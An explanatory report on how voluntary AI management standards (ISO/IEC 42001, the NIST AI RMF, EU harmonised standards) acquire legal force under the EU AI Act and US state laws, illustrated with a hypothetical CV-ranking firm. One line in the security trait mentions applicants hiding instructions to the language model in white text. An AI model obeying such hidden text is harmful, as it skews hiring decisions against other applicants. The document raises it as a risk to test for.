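# How voluntary AI management standards entered law, and whether they reach catastrophic risk

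## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A technical standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as threading a screw or running a hospital laboratory. Most standards are voluntary, so a company that ignores one breaks no law, though it may lose customers who insist on it.

Two documents of this kind are widely used for artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST AI RMF) is guidance on finding and handling the risks of AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares both documents with EU law, dates the NIST framework to 26 January 2023 and the ISO/IEC standard to December 2023.

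Legislators in the European Union and some American states have since attached legal consequences to voluntary AI management standards. Their methods differ, and the method determines what a company gains by following a standard and what action a regulator or an injured person can still take against that company. It also bears on whether standards for running an organisation well can help prevent an AI disaster.

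### Who writes standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, is its counterpart for electrical technology. Neither is a government. They write AI standards jointly, which is why those standards are labelled ISO/IEC. Europe's equivalents, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In its published answers on AI standards, the European Commission describes the committee's members as experts from industry, society and academia who apply through their national bodies. An agreement between CEN and ISO lets the Europeans adopt an international standard whole or refer to it in one of their own. NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce and issues its framework itself.

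A standard that CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not draft the standard. The Commission requested standards for AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force.

None of the standards bodies can compel companies to follow their standards, but companies face some commercial pressure to do so. Dhiman observes that US agencies and procurement offices increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline, so a company that wants public contracts may find it hard to avoid.

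### Rules about work and rules about results

A performance requirement sets a limit that a product must meet. For example, a rule might say that a restaurant's refrigerator must stay at or below 5 °C, which anyone with a thermometer can check. A process standard governs how an organization works and lets it set its own limits. It might require the restaurant to put someone in charge of food safety, decide on a safe temperature, log the refrigerator's temperature twice a day and investigate when something goes wrong. A careful cook will choose a limit near 5 °C anyway, but a careless one can choose 9 °C, keep faithful logs and satisfy an auditor who looks only at the paperwork.

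ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF both deal with process. According to Dhiman, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's procedures and leaves context, contract or law to define which risks are high or unacceptable.

The European standards are supposed to go further. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre, calls for standards that cover the AI product as well as the organisation behind it, and that specify outcomes as well as processes. But it also says that a standard may not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk AI system. It proposes rules for choosing a threshold and showing that the choice is appropriate, so even a product standard could leave the threshold itself to the company.

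### Certification and accreditation

A company can ask an outside firm to audit its management system against ISO/IEC 42001. If the auditors find that the system meets the standard, the firm issues a certificate. ISO does not issue certificates itself. In accreditation, a separate body, usually a national one, checks whether the firm has the competence and independence to do such audits. Accredited certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to Dhiman. The NIST framework has no certification scheme.

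An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI and does not certify any particular model. Dhiman warns against treating it as equivalent to legal conformity. The certificate helps a company in a legal dispute only to the extent that a statute or court gives it weight.

### Five legal routes

Suppose a company that followed a recognised standard is accused of selling software that ranks older job applicants unfairly. How much the standard helps the company depends on which of five routes the law has taken to give the standard force.

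The EU gives voluntary standards legal force through a presumption of conformity. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The company has to show that it followed the standard, and an authority that still thinks the product is unlawful has to prove that it is.

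*Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, by adamleonsmith, points out that without that publication a standard has no special legal status, however sound or widely used it is. Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements in question, so a standard on quality management creates no presumption that the ranking software is accurate. The Joint Research Centre adds that pure guidance cannot support a presumption at all. That would exclude a document like the NIST framework.

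American legislators have used two devices that lawyers often call "safe harbors". *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, applies the term to both in describing Colorado's AI act of 2024. One is the rebuttable presumption, a fact that a court takes as true until the other side disproves it. If the company proves that it took the steps the statute lists, the state must then prove that the company still failed to take reasonable care. The other is the affirmative defense. The company must prove every element of it, and if it succeeds, it escapes liability even where the state has shown a violation.

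Colorado's 2024 act included both a rebuttable presumption and a defense, but only the defense depended directly on a standard. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company using the defense had to comply with a recognised risk management framework that the act or the attorney general designated, and take specified measures to discover and correct violations. The presumption applied to companies that complied with the act's own duties. Neither provision protected anyone, because the state replaced the act before it took effect, as the law firm Taft records in *Colorado Act Legislation*.

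A legislature can also use a standard to help judge whether a business has met a legal duty. The same Colorado act, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required businesses that use high-risk AI systems to run a risk management program. The program had to be reasonable in light of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a framework at least substantially equivalent to the act's requirements, as well as the size of the business, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data. The attorney general would have had to prove that the program was missing or unreasonable. The business could have cited a standard in reply, but that would not have settled the matter. A business also needed such a program to claim the presumption of reasonable care, so the standards indirectly affected whether it could do so.

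A lighter duty requires a company only to state publicly how it has used standards, as California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models does. The enforcer must then prove that the statement is missing or false, and the company has to prove that it followed a standard only if it has claimed to.

The remaining route doesn't require a statute about AI. In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured person must prove that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Either side may offer a standard as evidence of reasonable care, and the court decides how much weight to give it. A rejected applicant's lawyer, for example, may use a standard against a company by asking why it never ran checks that its competitors had adopted years earlier.

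### Fixed and moving references

A law that refers to a standard has to account for revisions to it. The EU does this by citing a fixed edition. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that a Commission decision in the Official Journal of 14 October 2026 cited EN 18286:2026, a European standard on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. The year is part of the reference, so if CEN and CENELEC revise the standard, the new edition carries no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too.

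Colorado's 2024 act referred instead to the "latest version" of the NIST AI RMF. Under a moving reference like this, NIST can change the standard that Colorado businesses are measured against without a vote in the state legislature. Dhiman reports that NIST has been revising the first version. The act named no edition of ISO/IEC 42001, so people could dispute whether a later edition would count.

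With a fixed reference, a company knows exactly which text applies and public authorities keep the decision, but the text can fall behind the technology. The Joint Research Centre noted in its brief that existing international standards did not address many modern AI systems, including those built on generative AI. A moving reference keeps up more easily, but a body outside the legislature can then change what the law requires, and a company that complied last year may have to check again.

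### High-risk is not the same as catastrophic

In the AI Act, a high-risk AI system is one with a particular kind of use. *Article 6*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two ways into the category. The system may be a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or the product itself, where EU product law requires an outside body to assess it. Or its use may appear on a list in the Act. That list, *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has eight areas:

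- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The entries include software that filters job applications, scores a person's credit or monitors students for cheating during tests. A listed system can avoid the label if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

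Companies do not yet have to meet the rules for these systems, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service timeline updated in October 2026. Late standards were one reason for the delay.

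Colorado's 2024 act also used the term "high-risk", but defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person, such as a decision on a job, a loan, housing or health care.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, very large economic damage or loss of control over AI. Laws that use the term set their own thresholds. The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often define these models by the amount of computation used to train them.

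The Joint Research Centre explains "high-risk" as covering systems that could do significant harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights of individuals. The term therefore doesn't measure how bad the worst outcome could be. A program that sorts CVs can be high-risk, but the ability to help someone make a biological weapon does not by itself put a frontier model in the category. The AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Some high-risk systems, such as one that controls part of a power grid, could also cause very large damage, and if a company builds a frontier model into a hiring tool, that tool falls under the rules for hiring tools. As of October 2026, however, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

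### Main dates, 2023 to 2026

- 26 January 2023: NIST releases the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework.
- December 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001.
- 17 May 2024: Colorado's governor signs Senate Bill 24-205, with its presumption and affirmative defense.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties to apply later.
- 14 May 2026: Colorado's governor signs Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces the 2024 act.
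- 8 July 2026: The EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems.
- July 2026: CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard in support of the AI Act.
- 14 October 2026: The Commission's citation of EN 18286:2026 appears in the Official Journal.

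## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework ask an organisation to do

A hypothetical firm of 60 people sells software that ranks job applicants. The software reads each CV, scores it and recommends the top fifth for interview. Employers in Europe and the United States buy it, and several have asked how the firm manages its AI. The firm decides to seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and use the NIST AI RMF.

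Both documents apply beyond hiring and beyond companies that build AI. According to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a standards seller's catalogue entry, ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. A bank that has bought a chatbot can therefore seek the same certificate as the developer of the model behind it.

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. Dhiman notes that the standard shares this layout with ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. An organisation that already follows either of those standards can reuse some of its procedures, such as its internal audit procedure. The clauses follow a cycle of planning the work, doing it, checking it, and acting on what the checks find.

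### Scope and policy

Under clause 4, the firm decides what its management system will cover. It first lists the people and bodies with a stake in the software, including employers, applicants and regulators, and what each expects or requires. It also identifies its own roles, as the provider of the ranking software and as a customer of the company whose language model it uses to extract job histories from CVs.

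The firm then writes a scope statement that includes the ranking software and leaves out a chat tool for interviewing candidates, which the firm is still building. The standard permits this. But if the firm starts selling the chat tool next year without widening the scope, its certificate will not cover that tool, and a customer will learn this only by reading the scope on the certificate.

Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to make sure that the organisation's AI policy and objectives fit its strategic direction, according to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. In the example, the chief executive signs a policy that commits the firm to test for unequal treatment by age and sex and to tell employers not to reject anyone on the score alone. It also makes the head of product responsible for AI risk. By this point the firm has a list of interested parties, a scope statement,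 a signed policy and a chart of responsibilities.

### The organisation sets its own risk criteria

Clauses 6.1.2 to 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 require a risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks and an assessment of the system's impact on people. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the organisation must assess both the likelihood and the impact of risks and compare the results with its risk criteria. These are its own rules for deciding which risks are acceptable. The standard requires these criteria but supplies no figures for them.

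The recruitment firm worries that its software favours younger applicants, so it runs 1,000 old applications through the ranking, 600 from people under 40 and 400 from people aged 40 or over. The software recommends 132 of the younger applicants (22%) and 68 of the older ones (17%). Dividing 17 by 22 gives a ratio of 0.77. The firm has set a minimum of 0.8, borrowed from an American rule of thumb about race and sex in hiring, so it records the risk as unacceptable.

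A competitor with identical software and a limit of 0.75 would record the same risk as acceptable. Both firms could earn the certificate.

The standard does not specify the right number, but an organisation is not completely free to choose its own. It has to take account of the law and its contracts, and an auditor can object if its criteria contradict its own policy. If the competitor had promised customers that age would make no difference to an applicant's chances, the auditor could reasonably ask how a limit of 0.75 fits that promise.

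The impact assessment covers the software's consequences for individuals, such as applicants, and for groups and society, including from foreseeable misuse. A risk assessment, by contrast, can easily drift towards the firm's own worries, such as lawsuits and lost customers. In the impact assessment, the firm records that a busy employer might reject everyone below the top fifth without opening their CVs, which would turn a modest difference in scores into a lost chance of a job. Although the impact assessment comes last in the numbering, its findings feed into the risk assessment, so it helps to start it early. Dhiman points to a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, for more detailed guidance.

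In the next step, treatment, the firm's engineers discover that the software gives weight to each applicant's graduation year. They remove that information, retrain the model and repeat the test. The software now recommends 21% of younger applicants (126) and 18.5% of older ones (74), a ratio of 0.88. The head of product signs a record of the change, the new result and the remaining gap, and accepts the remaining risk on the firm's behalf.

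### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, which are measures an organisation takes to deal with risks, under nine objectives by Dhiman's count. They cover AI policies, internal responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of the AI system, data, information for users and others, the organisation's own use of AI, and its dealings with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls. Annex C describes sources of risk, such as model drift, in which a model's performance declines as conditions change.

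The organisation first decides which controls its risks require, then compares them with Annex A to check whether it has missed any. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. Hyperproof, another compliance software company, groups this document with the risk assessment in its outline of the standard.

The recruitment firm includes the control on data quality because it trains its model on past hiring decisions. It leaves out a control on the responsible use of AI systems, saying that only its customers use the software. An auditor might test that reason by asking how the firm hires its own staff. If the firm uses the software to rank its own applicants, it can't justify leaving out the control on that basis.

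An organisation that includes a control still has a lot to decide. The control on data quality, for example, requires the firm to define its data requirements and make sure the data meet them. It does not specify how many older applicants the training data must contain, or how the firm should handle unfair past decisions.

### Running, checking and correcting the system

Clause 7 covers support, meaning staff, training and the control of documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out what it has planned. It must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever it makes a significant change. For instance, when the supplier of the language model replaces it with a new version, the recruitment firm should run the test again, because last year's ratio of 0.88 may no longer hold. It files the result with the date and model version.

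iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists monitoring, measurement, internal audits and management reviews under Clause 9, which covers checking. Internal auditors should not audit their own work. This is difficult in a company of 60 people, so the firm uses someone from its finance team and pays for a short course. The auditor finds that two of the last nine software releases went to customers without an age test. The managers discuss this at their yearly review, along with complaints from applicants, and add the minutes to the firm's records.

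Clause 10 requires the firm to correct the failure and deal with its cause. The firm tests the two releases. It finds that an engineer skipped the tests to meet a deadline, so it changes its release system to block untested versions. The firm can still be certified after such a failure, and an auditor may be more suspicious of a company whose internal audits never find anything.

### How certification works

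ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. They would look at the recruitment firm's scope statement, risk criteria and statement of applicability, and check that it has planned its internal audit and management review. In stage 2 they interview staff and compare records with practice to check that the organisation does what its documents describe. At the recruitment firm, they might pick a release and ask to see its age test.

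If the auditors find a major nonconformity, meaning a serious failure to meet the standard, the firm must fix it before the certifier can issue a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the firm only needs an acceptable plan to fix it.

Auditors work from samples. If they choose three of the firm's nine releases at random, there is about a 42% chance that they will miss both of the releases that went out untested. In a large organisation, they may also visit only some of the sites. A certificate therefore records the auditors' judgement of the management system from the evidence they saw, and a certified organisation may still have gaps that nobody has noticed.

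After that, the certifier carries out yearly surveillance audits, which are smaller than the first audit and need not cover every clause each time. Before the three years are up, it does a fuller audit to decide whether to renew the certificate. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the organisation stops meeting the standard.

Bodies that certify AI management systems have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, only since July 2025. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that audit and certify against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the market. An experienced factory auditor, for example, may not recognise a sensible test of a ranking model.

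ISO/IEC 42006 also covers how long an audit should take. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* lists an annex on audit time, another with worked examples and a template for the certificate. Certifiers compete for clients, who pay for the auditors' time, so without a standard a certifier could win business by offering a very short audit. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to check certifiers. But for about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, certifiers had no published standard specific to this work.

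### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The functions contain 19 categories, divided into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome for the organisation to achieve, such as clear, documented responsibilities. NIST does not intend the subcategories as a checklist, and an organisation may choose those that suit its needs and resources.

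The Govern function applies to all the other work. It covers policies, training, the responsibility of senior executives, and risks from other companies' software and data. The recruitment firm can reuse much of what it wrote for clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001. The firm also makes an inventory of its AI systems, and writes a procedure for retiring old ones safely and a plan in case its supplier's language model fails.

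In Map, the firm works to understand the system and the setting in which people will use it. It writes down who will use the software, for what kinds of job, and the limits of what it knows about the software's performance. For example, it has tested the ranking on CVs in English for office jobs, but never on CVs for nurses or welders. It estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. By the end, the firm should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead, and it records that decision with the reasons.

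Measure covers testing before release and while the system is in use. The age test falls under a subcategory on fairness and bias, which sets no limit of its own. NIST also recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, and documenting the risks that the organisation cannot measure. The recruitment firm, for example, can find out how well the people whom employers hired went on to perform, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. It therefore cannot directly count the good candidates that its software missed, and it says so in the test report.

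Under manage, the organisation decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk it has found. It should also consider whether something other than AI would do the job. The firm writes a response to each serious risk and tells employers about the remaining gap between younger and older applicants. It also builds a switch that turns off the ranking for a customer and delivers the CVs unsorted. If something goes wrong, it records the incident and informs the people affected, including applicants.

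Like ISO/IEC 42001, NIST lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that organisations should follow any existing rules and define a reasonable tolerance where there are none. It advises stopping development when a system presents catastrophic risks, but leaves the organisation to judge whether a system does.

NIST also warns that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right culture or incentives, and that effective risk management depends on commitment from senior people.

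### Seven traits and the conflicts between them

The framework describes trustworthy AI by seven traits. For the recruitment software, they raise questions like these:

- Valid and reliable: do high scores go to people who can do the job, and does the same CV get a similar score every time?
- Safe: could the software endanger life, health, property or the environment? For a ranking tool this is usually a minor issue.
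- Secure and resilient: can an applicant raise a score by hiding instructions to the language model in white text?
- Accountable and transparent: can applicants find out that software ranked them, and who is responsible for the result?
- Explainable and interpretable: can the firm describe how the software reaches a score, and can a recruiter tell what the score means?
- Privacy-enhanced: does the software work out things that applicants chose not to reveal, such as a pregnancy or an illness?
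- Fair, with harmful bias managed: do some groups do worse for reasons unrelated to the job?

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other traits of trustworthy AI. For example, a hiring system that ranks applicants at random might treat all groups alike, but employers should not use it because its rankings don't measure who can do the job.

The traits can also conflict. To test for age bias, the firm needs to know applicants' ages, which is personal information that a firm concerned about privacy would prefer not to hold. NIST gives other examples, such as a more accurate model that is harder to interpret. Analysis can show how much of one trait an organisation gives up for another, but NIST accepts that analysis cannot settle which to prefer, because that depends on the values at stake. NIST says the organisation should be open about its choice and justify it.

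### Profiles, and no certificate

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. NIST mentions a hiring profile as an example but prescribes no template. An organisation can also write a current profile, which describes how it manages AI now, and a target profile, which describes how it wants to manage it. If the recruitment firm tests for age bias once a year but wants to test every release, the two profiles will differ on that point, and the firm can add the change to its action plan.

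Other profiles cover a technology or activity that many sectors share. One is NIST's Generative AI Profile, dated 26 July 2024 on the agency's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. According to Dhiman, it identifies twelve areas of risk and suggests more than two hundred actions. The recruitment firm could use this profile to examine the language model it buys in. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note, an early outline, for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

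Without a certificate, the firm can only tell customers that it uses the NIST AI RMF, and they learn little from that claim because the firm may choose which subcategories to apply. A consultant could review its work and write a favourable letter, but the letter would carry only the consultant's authority, so a careful customer would ask to see the firm's records.

### The revision of the NIST framework

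As of early December 2026 NIST had not finished revising the framework, so version 1.0 is still the current one.

In 2023, NIST planned a formal review of the framework by 2028 and set up a numbering system in which 1.1 would mark a minor revision and 2.0 a major one. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online excerpt from the framework, the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave the agency several tasks, including removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

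The text at risk clearly includes one of the six categories under govern, which gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and a subcategory under map, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context. It is harder to predict what will happen to the subcategory on testing for fairness and bias, which concerns how the software behaves rather than who is in the workforce. That subcategory matters most to the recruitment firm. The firm should note in its records that it used version 1.0, so that nobody judges its 2026 work against a later version.

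Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs the use of the term "super intelligence", and NIST reports on its main AI page, *Super intelligence*, that it is updating its communications to match. On 30 September, NIST still listed the framework on that page as the AI Risk Management Framework.

### The two documents side by side

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Requirements in clauses 4 to 10, plus 38 controls in Annex A | Four functions with 72 subcategories |
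| What a user may leave out | Controls, with a written reason; none of the clauses | Any part |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The organisation, within the law | The organisation, within the law |
| Typical records | Scope statement, risk criteria, statement of applicability, audit reports, management review minutes | System inventory, context record, test reports, list of remaining risks, profiles |
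| Outside check | Certification audit, then yearly surveillance | None |
| Cost of the text | Standards bodies sell it | Free |

The recruitment firm can use many of its records as evidence for both documents, including its age test and its record of who is responsible for AI risk. NIST has published crosswalks, tables that match parts of its framework to parts of international standards. Dhiman considers such tables useful but warns that they can make documents with different purposes look interchangeable.

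A firm that had followed only the NIST framework would probably fail an ISO/IEC 42001 audit at first, because it would have no statement of applicability and perhaps no internal audits. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 might never have asked whether its software is explainable, since it chooses its own AI objectives and tests. In both cases, a customer who wants to know how the software treats older applicants needs to see the test result and the limit the firm compared it with.

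## How the EU AI Act turns a standard into a presumption of conformity

The recruitment firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives it no presumption of conformity in the EU, and neither do the records it keeps under the NIST framework. To gain that presumption, it would have to follow a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. For the first AI standard, the procedure leading to citation took almost three and a half years.

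The presumption of conformity is part of an approach to product law that the EU has used since 1985, in which legislators set general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but doesn't specify a percentage or a test. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, needs more specific requirements to follow.

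### The Commission's request

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023 (request M/593), when the Act was still a proposal. On 23 June 2025 it replaced that request with decision C(2025) 3871 (M/613), which follows the Act's final text. CEN and CENELEC were free to refuse both requests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requests standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards may specify technologies, processes or methods. Where applicable, they must also include test methods and objectively verifiable criteria. A standard that only required the recruitment firm to "consider" age bias would not meet this requirement.

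Each standard must state which legal requirements it covers, because the Commission needs this information to cite the standard. CEN and CENELEC may reuse an ISO or IEC standard, but only if its definitions and objectives are compatible with the Act's.

The new deadline was 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision, although CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays the previous September. They missed the deadline, and adamleonsmith reported that the expected date had moved to 2026.

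### Drafting, enquiry and vote

Working groups of experts in the joint committee JTC 21 write the drafts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as non-voting observers, according to the European Commission's reply of 12 February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Five of them work in the compliance unit of the Commission's AI Office. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

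When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Anyone may comment through their national standards body, so a German trade union would send its comments to the German body. Normally the national bodies then hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the result.

In October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards agreed to shorten this procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two changes, which the boards hoped would deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. Second, if the enquiry on a draft went well, the draft would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next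 edition.

The second change could leave known errors in a standard. If the trade union spotted a flaw in a test for age bias but the national bodies approved the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the flaw in it. The corrected edition would then need its own citation. CEN-CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry stays open to everyone.

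### Assessment and citation

The Commission then decides whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. For the AI standards, it is using its own staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, who work from a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN-CENELEC for outside consultants. The checklist says that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that other people should be able to reproduce its tests. It also says that requirements should cover the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company. That criterion fits a product standard, such as one for boilers, better than a quality management standard, which is mostly about the company.

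The Commission can decline to cite a standard or cite it with a restriction, but it cannot rewrite the text. Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first to complete the process. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission's part took about three months, and most of the delay had come earlier, during drafting.

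### What the presumption changes in a dispute

An authority can try to disprove the presumption of conformity that manufacturers gain by relying on cited standards. The Commission therefore overstated the protection when it described these manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant" in its reply to the Ombudsman.

Suppose the Commission has cited a standard on data quality by 2028, and a Spanish authority suspects that the recruitment firm trained its software on unsuitable data. The firm uses its records to show that it followed the standard. The authority then has to prove that the records are wrong, or that the data break the law anyway. Without a cited standard, the firm would have to explain why its own method of choosing data satisfies the Act, and it could not be sure that the authority would agree.

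The firm may still choose its own method. But in a September 2025 letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman notes that following the standards can in practice be companies' only way to demonstrate compliance.

It is unclear whether the Article 40 presumption covers the duty to have a quality management system, which is in Article 17. In its 2025 request, the Commission described the presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. But it has also treated Article 17 as a requirement for which a standard can give a presumption, and it asked for a standard on quality management. A provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 should check the current wording of Article 40 and the decision that cites the standard.

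A provider with a presumption of conformity for every requirement could still face regulatory action or lawsuits. Article 82 of the AI Act lets an authority demand action on a system that complies with it but presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Customers can also sue under national law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier over stone fill that swelled and damaged a building. The EU's Court of Justice held that a presumption under EU construction products law did not decide whether the stone was fit for sale under Irish law. The ruling concerned an older law with different wording, but an employer suing the recruitment firm over faulty software could make a similar argument.

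### When an outside body must assess the system

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who does it.

In seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, including employment, the provider assesses itself. The recruitment firm would review its own quality management system and technical documents, then sign a declaration. It would do this whether or not it had followed a harmonised standard, so following one does not affect whether an outsider examines the software.

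In biometrics, however, a company that sells software for identifying people in a crowd may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own substitute for them, to show that it meets the requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. As long as EN 18286 is the only cited standard, the company effectively cannot assess itself, because there are no cited standards for the accuracy of its system or the quality of its data.

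AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products already requires. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards. Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

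Companies that adopt ISO/IEC 42001 usually hire an auditor because they want the certificate. Under Article 43, however, a company that adopts a harmonised standard may be able to avoid an outside assessment it would otherwise need. Without that assessment, compliance depends on how precise the standard is and how honestly the company applies it, at least until an authority investigates.

### Common specifications

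In place of a harmonised standard, the Commission can adopt a common specification, which is its own set of technical rules. Article 41, as adopted in 2024, allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It also requires that no standard on the subject has been cited and that none is expected within a reasonable time.

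Following a common specification gives a provider the same kind of presumption as following a harmonised standard. A provider that departs from the specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which makes a common specification harder to depart from than a harmonised standard.

In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, although it could have argued after August 2025 that CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. However, guidance would not give the recruitment firm a presumption of conformity.

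### New dates and unfinished standards

The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal nine days earlier. In its recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the European Union said that delays in producing standards and in setting up national systems for supervision and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

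The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, providers will have to comply without them unless legislators grant another delay.

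Most of the standards were still drafts in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. Many of the published ones are reports or deal with other matters, such as the skills of AI ethicists. The table below matches by title the ten subjects of the Commission's request with the main documents on the Luxembourg list.

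| Subject requested | Article of the AI Act | Main documents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228, draft |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284, draft; prEN 18283 on bias, draft |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1, draft |
| Transparency for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2, draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3, draft |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281 on computer vision, draft |
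| Robustness | 15 | None with this title |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282, draft |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, published |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285, draft |

The missing standards include those that matter most to job applicants. EN 18286 can help the recruitment firm organise its work, but the drafts on data, bias and accuracy deal more directly with how the software treats people.

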